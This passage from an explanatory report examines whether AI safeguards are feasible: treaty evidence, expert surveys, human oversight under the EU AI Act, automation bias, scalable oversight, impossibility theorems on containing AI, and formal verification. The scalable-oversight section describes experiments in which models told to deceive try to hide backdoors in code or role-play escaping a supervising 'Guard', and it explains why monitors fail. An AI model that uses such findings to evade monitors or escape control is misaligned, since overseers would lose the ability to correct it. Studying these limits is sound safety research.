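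To compare outcomes as different as child labour and foreign investment, the researchers converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A small effect measured in a large sample can have a higher z-statistic than a large effect measured in a small one, so the combined figures are better evidence of whether treaties had an effect than of how large it was. A finding of no significant effect can also mean that the studies were too weak to detect one, and Poirier and Hoffman allow for this.

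It is also hard to tell what would have happened without a treaty. Studies of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have reached different results, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* raises the possibility that statistics can't settle the question. Almost every state has joined the treaty, leaving few non-members for comparison, and states that don't want nuclear weapons have less reason to stay out.

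How the review applies to AI depends on which of the treaties it covers are most like a training limit. Such a limit would be meant to improve security, and security treaties did badly. But it would regulate companies and markets, as trade and finance treaties do, and those did well. The resemblance to trade treaties is probably weaker, because they give each member something it wants, such as access to a market, whereas a training limit would require each party to give up an advantage in return for restraint by the others.

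Treaties negotiated among fewer than about five countries seemed to do better, which favours an agreement among the few states with frontier developers. But the review covered only treaties with more than two members, which excludes an agreement between the United States and China alone. Studies also found larger effects around the time of signing than later, which Poirier takes as a sign that negotiation itself changes behaviour. If so, a training limit might have most of its effect early, although it would have to hold for years.

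### Asking experts

Surveys are a quicker way to estimate feasibility. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues invited 303 experts to rate 27 safety measures that developers could adopt. The 76 who took part rated how well each measure would reduce four kinds of risk, and could mark it "not feasible" if scientific or technical understanding was too poor to carry it out robustly. Every measure counted as technically feasible for at least 91 per cent of them.

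| Measure | Technically feasible | Would effectively reduce risk (range across four risks) |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 98% | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 99% | 70–86% |
| Outside audits of models before release | 98% | 62–87% |
| Risk thresholds set by a third party that trigger a halt | 97% | 51–78% |

These percentages are weak evidence of whether a government could achieve the results. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it, which are among the conditions most in doubt. Calling a halt "feasible" under these assumptions means only that companies would know how to stop, not that a legislature would make them. Experts also noted that auditors lack standard evaluation methods and may lack independence,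 yet 98 per cent counted audits as technically feasible.

People from industry were also underrepresented, making up 17.2 per cent of those invited but only 7.9 per cent (six people) of those who answered. They may know most about the practical difficulties, although they also have an interest in exaggerating them. The experts answered in 2024, when the leading models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so their answers may not hold for the agents that developers now have to contain.

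In a newer survey, *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked 53 experts to rate 105 areas of research on the reliability and security of AI from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Tractability meant how far spending $10 million could lead to significant progress. This is closer to feasibility as philosophers define it, because the experts judged what would follow from a specified attempt, but it concerns progress in research, not success in governance. Some ratings may come from a handful of specialists, because the researchers encouraged people to rate only the areas they knew.

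*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can reconsider after seeing a summary of the group's views. In mid-2024, its 29 European participants, few of whom came from industry, judged the feasibility and desirability of policies separately. Separating the two judgments makes it harder for experts to call a policy infeasible merely because they dislike it. The researchers also asked for written reasons, so readers can see whether an expert doubted the technology, the regulator or the politics.

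A much larger Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drew on 272 experts. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), the experts judged the severity and probability of 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025, along with who was vulnerable and who was responsible for acting. The results can help a government decide which risks deserve attention first, but they don't show which safeguards it could put in place, since a risk may be both severe and very hard to reduce.

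The weight these opinions deserve depends partly on how well experts predict progress in AI, and the record gives reason for caution. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI benchmarks. They expected the best model to score about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and it scored about 50 per cent. Progress on resisting deliberately misleading images, however, was slower than they expected. This was one exercise with a few benchmarks. If the same pattern held for governance, dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner than experts expect and safeguards later, so a target that seemed achievable in time on both estimates might miss its deadline.

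Steinhardt could measure these errors because each forecast specified a test, a date and a score. Judgements about the feasibility of safeguards rarely include such details. Uuk and colleagues' "not feasible" option had no deadline, so it is hard to say what later event would prove a respondent wrong.

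## Can people effectively oversee AI systems in use?

Experiments can settle some feasibility questions that expert surveys leave open, such as whether a person assigned to watch an AI system will notice its mistakes and correct them in time. Researchers studied this problem in aviation decades before modern AI and have since run hundreds of experiments in which people work alongside AI systems.

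### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, lending and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Providers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. The duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to an annotated copy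 of *Article 14*.

The article does not define "effectively". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition. It treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argues that an overseer can do this reliably only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | What Article 14 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that would really reduce the risk | Means to override an output and stop the system |
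| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the risk and choose that action | A design that helps the overseer understand and monitor the system |
| Self-control | The attention and freedom to decide and follow through | Help in staying aware of automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk | Nothing specific |

A stop button that doesn't work gives an overseer no causal power. A working button helps little if the overseer has to watch a fleet of self-driving vehicles and the job is too dull for anyone to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. An experiment with a simulated drone crash in *Don't blame me* (2026) fits this view. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less informed, and less connected to the crash, than those who had one.

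Article 14 is strongest on causal power and weakest on attention and motivation. It calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but knowing about the bias does not make a tired person alert. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds this awareness duty hard to enforce and criticises the Act for concentrating on providers when the system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. The organisation that uses the system usually decides how many cases each overseer handles, how long their shifts last and whether a manager complains when they slow things down.

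### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" oversight. Green found little evidence that any of these approaches worked. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official rubber-stamp each one, and officials who do use their discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges, by contrast, often overrode risk-scoring tools, frequently to detain people the tools had recommended for release.

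None of the documents that called for "meaningful" oversight defined it precisely. Many recommended explanations of the algorithm's output, but studies had found that these could make people trust its mistakes more. Automation bias also persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. Green concluded that oversight rules create a false sense of security and shift blame to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators, although the chief and the companies had chosen to put the system into use.

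Green's evidence mostly concerns older predictive algorithms, and some of it comes from participants with little reason to try hard. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers to judge matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Green also mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

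Expertise does not remove the problem, however. A 2017 meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that faulty decision-support software made a wrong clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely. Effort matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

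People also reject correct advice from machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which members of the US Military Academy and of the general public identified aircraft with the help of suggestions. The rate of following incorrect advice was 9.0 per cent in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Telling people to distrust the machine might therefore lead them to accept less incorrect advice but reject more correct advice.

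Overseers have more to check in an AI agent's work than in a single recommendation. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic programming skills each complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automated checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants found and fixed only 28 of the 71 defects, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

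Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that a longer review would have caught more. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and a laboratory exercise lacks the consequences of a real job, but an overseer's confidence is poor evidence that the work is sound.

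### Whether people and AI do better together

Imperfect checking might still be worthwhile if a person and a machine together outperformed either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

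The outcome depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better at the task alone. In one experiment, people classified pictures of birds with 81 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 90 per cent. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Across all the experiments, the combination did better than the human alone when the human was stronger (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

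This is a problem for oversight because organisations often adopt AI where they expect it to outperform their staff. Sterz and colleagues observe that the people whose imperfections the system was meant to overcome then oversee it.

More capable AI has not changed the average result. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces content such as text, images or code. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, and in these, people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Almost none of the studies had appeared in the earlier analysis, so the two analyses reached similar results from largely separate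 evidence. But results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers hand-checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

Both meta-analyses measure average performance. A reviewer who introduces ten trivial errors but prevents one fatal one makes a system safer while lowering its accuracy. The meta-analyses are therefore good evidence against the claim that a human check makes decisions more accurate, but much weaker evidence about whether it prevents rare, serious failures.

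### Speed, volume and expertise

A person can oversee a system in real time only if they understand what it is doing and can intervene before the harm occurs. Manheim and Homewood doubt that people can do this for AI-written changes to complex software, because even the software's developers often don't understand what a change will affect. They also distinguish reviewers who make slips from reviewers who lack the necessary understanding. A second reviewer may catch a slip, but adding reviewers doesn't help if none of them could recognise the fault.

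An operator can calculate how many reviewers it needs to keep up with a system's decisions. In the hypothetical case shown in the table, a system makes 20,000 decisions a day, and each reviewer can do six hours of careful checking a day. The table gives the number of reviewers needed to check every decision, or only the 2 per cent that a filter marks as risky.

| Time per decision | Reviewers to check all 20,000 | Reviewers to check 400 |
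|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 28 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 167 | 4 |
| 10 minutes | 556 | 12 |

If an AI system produces 20,000 outputs a day, checking each one for three minutes takes 1,000 hours, which would cancel much of the saving from automation. An operator can use fewer reviewers by hurrying them or by having them check only the outputs that a filter flags. Hurried reviewers may miss more mistakes, and nobody reviews the mistakes that the filter doesn't flag.

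Sending more cases to people can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as an agent asks for more approvals and gradually begins to approve everything. Beyond some point, each extra request leaves the reviewer less attention for dangerous cases. This result comes from a model, not a trial with real reviewers, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites reports of the same "approval fatigue" among people who use agents.

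AI companies are already struggling to review the volume of code that AI writes. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. The paper quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Fewer comments might mean that the code had improved, so this is only indirect evidence of weaker review.

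Expertise helps, but it is scarce. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners resolved 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of using AI agents made no measurable difference. Relying on AI may also erode expertise. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library became worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. These measures might slow the loss of skill, but they take up working hours.

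*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the oversight a process needs minus the oversight it gets. More automation can widen this gap by producing more work to check and leaving fewer people able to check it. A company may also have enough capable reviewers but choose not to use them because of the cost.

### Using AI to supervise AI

If people can't keep up with the AI systems they oversee, other AI systems might help them. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker person or model supervise a stronger AI. One such method is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them.

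Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success changes as the supervisor falls further behind. They had language models play four games, each between a "Guard" that tries to maintain oversight and a "Houdini" that tries to defeat it. They measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess and convert win rates into points. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

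1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The Guard has a 50 per cent chance of winning when the ratings are equal, 24 per cent when it is 200 points behind, 9 per cent at 400 points and 1 per cent at 800.

These ratings measure skill at a particular game. Engels and colleagues plotted them against ratings of general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. In their model, game skill stays flat until a system is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and flattens again when there is nothing left to learn. The slope differed between games. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the inspector.

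Engels and colleagues also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Each step covers a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed. The table gives the estimated chance of success, with the best number of steps, when the final system is 400 points ahead of the first supervisor in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
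|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group of villagers find the one secret enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The Debate figure is much higher than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The chance of success generally fell further as the gap widened.

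These percentages are not estimates of how often real oversight would fail. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a model that became deceptive through training may behave differently. The hidden code was simpler than a real attack and often obvious to people, and role-playing an escape is much easier than carrying one out. In the debates, the two sides could not conspire against the judge. The calculation for nested oversight treats the steps as independent, although a mistake at one step could carry over to the next. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the fitted lines may not hold for current systems. The difference between the games is probably the more durable finding, and it suggests that a supervisor should look for tasks in which checking is easier than cheating.

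Later work includes the human in the calculation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person who questions a stronger model before accepting its answer. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If a false claim had a 30 per cent chance of surviving each of five independent checks, it would survive all five only about 0.2 per cent of the time. But a person who lacks the knowledge to spot the error may miss it in every round, so the checks are not independent. In two studies with human judges, *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found that it was hard to give useful help to people who knew the AI was usually right.

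As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. Developers do use AI for checking less formally, including by automatically monitoring a model's written reasoning. One OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that staff had no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read another's output. Two copies of the same model are equally capable, which avoids the skill gap, but they are likely to share blind spots.

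### Overseeing the whole system

Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this evidence and reply that it concerns the wrong job, since people can oversee a system without having to think faster than it does. Most of the experiments test someone who checks one output at a time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this person, who is "in the loop", with someone "over the loop", who sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance.

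Aviation already works this way. As Manheim and Homewood point out, its rules specify the altitudes, speeds and weather in which an autopilot may fly, so the pilot doesn't have to approve each movement of the controls. Experiments offer some support for the approach with AI too. In *AutoAnalysis*, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this finding was exploratory and may have other causes. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system goes ahead with it, and if it has several, a person picks one. On some tasks, this was more accurate than letting the person choose from every option.

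Evaluations can also cover people and AI working together. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes reporting the reliability, cost and oversight burden of a specific combination of people and AI, instead of certifying the AI alone. Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to select pieces of AI-assisted research and question the people responsible for them, as examiners question a doctoral student. Those people would have to answer without AI help. If nobody on the team could explain a piece well enough, the team would stop developing it until someone could.

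Suppose that 1 per cent of the hypothetical system's 20,000 daily decisions are wrong, and that auditors check a random 200 a day, which takes ten hours at three minutes each. Their sample will contain about 60 errors a month, enough to estimate the error rate and notice if it doubles, provided they recognise the errors. If they recognise only 39 per cent, as the programmers did, they will estimate the rate at about 0.4 per cent. The operator can correct for this by planting known errors in the sample and measuring how many the auditors catch. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, and difficulty can vary widely. In the programming experiment, people resolved between 8 and 75 per cent of defects, depending on the task.

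Auditing a sample of decisions is a poor way to catch rare disasters. If a system makes 20,000 decisions a day and one in 100,000 is catastrophic, it makes a catastrophic decision about every five days. Auditors who check 1 per cent of decisions would see one about every 500 days, by which time about 100 would have happened. To prevent such failures, someone has to limit in advance what the system can do, which requires knowing which actions are dangerous. Setting such limits is realistic for a pump that delivers a drug within a fixed range of doses, but much less so for a general-purpose agent with access to a company's computers.

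Statistics about a whole system also do little to help a person it has wrongly refused a loan. An appeal might help, but Green notes that appeals put the burden on people already harmed, many of whom don't know they can ask for a review or can't afford to pursue one. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to override the system in any particular situation, so periodic audits alone can't satisfy it.

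The reply therefore succeeds for frequent, reversible errors, if the auditors can recognise them and have the power to halt or change the system. Regulators would still need a way to check that a given arrangement works, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests can't easily do this. One option is to plant errors during normal working hours and allow the system into use only if the overseers catch a set share of them. This fits Green's position, as Sterz and colleagues summarise it, that no rule should rely on people to oversee a system until there is evidence that they can. Radiologists who read scans at their usual pace might well pass such a test, but on present evidence a lone reviewer approving hundreds of an agent's actions a day probably would not.

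## Do mathematical impossibility results rule out control of AI?

Several researchers argue that theorems about computers make it impossible to control a sufficiently advanced AI. If they are right, laws that demand such control will fail, however much funding governments provide and however much time and training employers give human reviewers. The argument rests on a result that the British mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936.

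### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish, or "halt", such as one that counts down from ten to zero. Others run forever, such as one that starts at 1 and keeps adding 1. For many programs, it is hard to tell whether they will halt. For example, mathematicians have long suspected that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but nobody has proved it. A program that tests these even numbers in order and stops at the first exception will halt only if the suspicion is wrong. Running it may never settle the question, because a program that has run for a century might still halt later.

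The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly determines whether the program would halt on that input. No such procedure exists, and the proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose that a perfect checker exists. Given any program and input, it correctly answers "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Use the checker to write a new program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and asks the checker what that program would do if its input were its own text.
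3. If the answer is "halts", Contrary enters an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops at once.
4. Run Contrary on its own text. If the checker answers "halts", Contrary runs forever, and if it answers "runs forever", Contrary halts. Either way the checker is wrong, so a perfect checker can't exist.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text as input, the diagonal entries show what each program does when given its own text. Contrary differs from every row at that row's diagonal entry. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare the checker to a library catalogue that predicts whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue fails for an author who reads the prediction about her own book and does the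 opposite.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print the letter X. If an instruction to print X is added to the end of a program that prints nothing, the new program prints X exactly when the original halts. A procedure that could always tell whether a program prints X would therefore also solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text alone, such as its number of lines, which a procedure can count for any program.

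### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the same reasoning to harm. They imagine a function, Harm, that correctly determines whether running a program on a given input would hurt people. The input may be as complex as the state of the world. A second function, Control, would let the program run if and only if Harm determined that doing so was harmless.

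The proof that Harm can't exist uses a program called HaltHarm. HaltHarm runs another program in isolation, where that program can't hurt anyone, and then carries out an instruction that harms people. It reaches that instruction only if the other program halts, so a perfect Harm function would solve the halting problem.

This shows only that no checker is right about all programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine could run any program and could take at least one action that harms people. Predicting this one machine on every possible input is then as hard as predicting every program. They conclude that containment is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm can solve every case.

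Their definition of containment is stricter than the everyday one. A control strategy must stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise allow it to act. A guard who never let the machine act would prevent harm but would not meet this definition, and neither would a guard who blocked some harmless actions as a precaution.

The claim also became more qualified over time. In their 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues called containment impossible in principle. In the 2021 version, they say this only of "total" containment and concede that approximate methods could, at best, bring the checker's error rate arbitrarily close to zero. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, has neither qualification. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) goes further and disputes the use of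 Rice's theorem for traits of intelligent machines.

### Claims about control in general

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collected more than 40 results that might limit AI or people's control of it, and recorded how well each had been proven. The claims most relevant to policy were among the least well proven.

| Claim | What it denies | Status in the survey |
|---|---|---|
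| Uncontainability | That people can always recognise a superintelligence's harmful intent in advance | Proven |
| Unverifiability | That people can fully verify all software and intelligent agents | Proven |
| Unpredictability | That people can predict a superhuman AI's actions precisely and consistently | Proven, but not rigorously |
| Uncontrollability | That humanity can stay safely in control of a superior intelligence | Proven, but not rigorously and only under "degenerate conditions" |
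| Uninterruptibility | That people can switch an intelligent agent off | Unproven, except under limited assumptions |

Yampolskiy's proof of uncontrollability concerns "explicit" control, in which an AI takes every order literally. It relies on paradoxical orders that refer to themselves, such as "disobey this order", where nothing the AI did could count as compliance. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the same proof applies to control over people, and even to a person's control over themselves. But an employee's inability to obey a paradox does not stop an employer from limiting which bank accounts the employee can use. Their survey leaves open whether people could control an AI that interprets orders with common sense or works out what they intended.

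In an interview with Yuan (2021), Alfonseca made a similar comparison, asking whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. It isn't, yet societies still restrict what people can do. The philosopher Haider also sets a very high standard, defining complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. As recently as 2026, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* claimed that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways.

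Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude only that nobody can obtain a 100 per cent guarantee of safety, and they hold that probabilistic guarantees are attainable.

### What the theorems leave open

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers work with particular programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Engineers can also write more complicated programs in ways that make them easier to analyse.

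This reply is incomplete if the particular program is an AI that can run any other program. CSER answers that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since useful problems are not arbitrary. That restriction would rule out more useful work now than in 2021, because writing and running code has become a large part of what AI agents do. But developers can control the conditions in which the code runs. For example, a program can't send an email from a computer with no network connection, so developers can rule that out without predicting what the program will compute.

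A checker that may answer "unknown" also escapes the contradiction, because answering "unknown" about Contrary is not a mistake. A regulator could then approve only the programs that the checker proves safe and refuse the rest. This would keep some harmless programs, perhaps many, off the market. A checker that always answered "unknown" would never be wrong, but it would be useless. Rice's theorem doesn't settle how many useful programs a checker could approve, which is an engineering question.

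Probabilistic assurance is possible too, but a low error rate can be misleading. A checker might wrongly approve only one in a million randomly chosen harmful programs, but an AI or a person trying to evade it won't choose at random and may search for a program that it wrongly approves. The error rate therefore needs to hold for the programs that the checker will face, including those designed to evade it.

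### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI is "aligned", meaning that its outputs always satisfy a stated standard. They propose building AI that is certain to stop. An ordinary neural network already stops each time it produces an output, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations such as addition and multiplication. If its input has L bits, someone could in principle check its output for all 2^L possible inputs.

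Checking every possible input quickly becomes impossible in practice. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with eight bits per pixel, has 6,272 bits, so there are 2^6272 possible images, or about 10^1888, far more than any computer could check. The question is decidable but intractable, meaning that a method exists but would take too long. The same problem applies to the objection that real computers escape Turing's proof because their memory is finite. Melo and colleagues note that one megabit of memory already has 2^1,000,000 possible states.

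They suggest filtering the network's outputs instead of checking every input beforehand. A "judge" program examines each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a harmless substitute. Every output then satisfies the judge, whatever the network computed. The hard part is writing a judge that captures what people want. AI developers already use filters that block harmful outputs, but these are usually trained models, which can make mistakes and so don't provide the same guarantee.

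AI agents are harder to check because they call a model repeatedly, possibly without limit, and because several outputs can be harmless separately but harmful together. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. Without a fixed limit, even a system that always stops eventually may face infinitely many possible inputs, and a checker might never finish testing them. The limit must also cover any program that the agent starts, or the agent could pass its work to one that keeps running.

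Melo and colleagues also propose giving the AI a goal that becomes less rewarding the longer it runs. They write its value as U = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with time t until it exceeds any possible reward. This is weaker than a counter because it works only if the AI pursues the goal its designers gave it, which is part of what they were trying to guarantee. A system that stops on schedule can still do damage before then. Melo and colleagues stress that halting makes it possible to check alignment but does not make the system aligned.

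### The dispute over proofs of safety

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise specification. Engineers have used it for train scheduling, chip designs and parts of operating systems. Researchers disagree about how much it could cover in AI.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) consider provable safety the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality or beyond. They want powerful hardware to refuse to run any program that comes without a proof that it follows agreed rules. A proof checker can be very simple, and one they cite has only 300 lines of code. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they don't trust, since no AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood.

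Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has four steps: discover a useful algorithm, specify what the code must do, write the code, and prove that it meets the specification. The last two have been very laborious. They describe the "gargantuan effort" that went into seL4, the verified core of an operating system, and expect AI to automate such work. But a better theorem-prover doesn't determine what the specification should be, and they would leave that step to humans with AI assistance.

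They also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This argument is sound for a finite computer that the mathematical description covers completely. It is less convincing for the physical world, where a proof may be missing only because people don't know enough to state the right assumptions.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of methods with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is correct. The result may be a proof that covers every input or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

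Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theoretical understanding reduced the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers achieved this without proving that a bridge could never fall, but they had a good theory of how loads affect materials. No comparable theory covers everything a general-purpose AI might do.

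Any such guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million if the model is adequate, and that there is a 1 per cent chance that it isn't. The overall risk could then be as high as

0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001,

or about 1 per cent. Improving the proof to one in a billion would barely change this figure. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to err towards overstating danger, which helps with known uncertainties but less with effects that nobody has thought of.

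Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, doubts that world models can support strong guarantees, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very difficult to obtain. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a separate problem, that neither "harm" nor "causation" is easy to formalise, and suggest using several specifications at once or learning them from data.

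DNA synthesis is a practical example of these problems. Tegmark and Omohundro propose machines that would refuse to make DNA without a proof that it was safe. A programmer could prove that a machine rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens. But a new pathogen would not be on the list, and proving that a new sequence is harmless would require an accurate model of its effects on the human body. The first proof is useful, but it does not establish that the DNA the machine makes is safe.

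In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification and supports a range of approaches, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. This middle position seems fair. The case for proof is strong for digital components with precise rules, such as software that controls access to a model's weights, but much weaker when the specification has to cover biology, politics or human behaviour.

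### Proofs about real neural networks

Neural networks are particularly hard to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful verified programs people eventually use will not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models seem too messy. They would use networks to discover algorithms, then convert those algorithms into ordinary code that people or machines can verify. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gave the example of a network trained to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's method as a short program, and his team proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. He called this a toy example, and nobody knows whether everything a large language model can do could be written as a comparably tidy program.

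Researchers can also prove properties of a network directly. A common target is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input don't change the network's answer. For example, a proof might show that no change to the pixels in one photograph, up to a stated size, would make a network mistake a stop sign for another sign. The proof would not cover other photographs or larger changes. According to Longterm Wiki, an unsigned reference site, the most advanced results apply to networks orders of magnitude smaller than frontier models and establish only limited properties of this kind. That is weak evidence about the exact state of the art, but it fits the doubts of Tegmark and Omohundro, who have strong reason to want such proofs to work.

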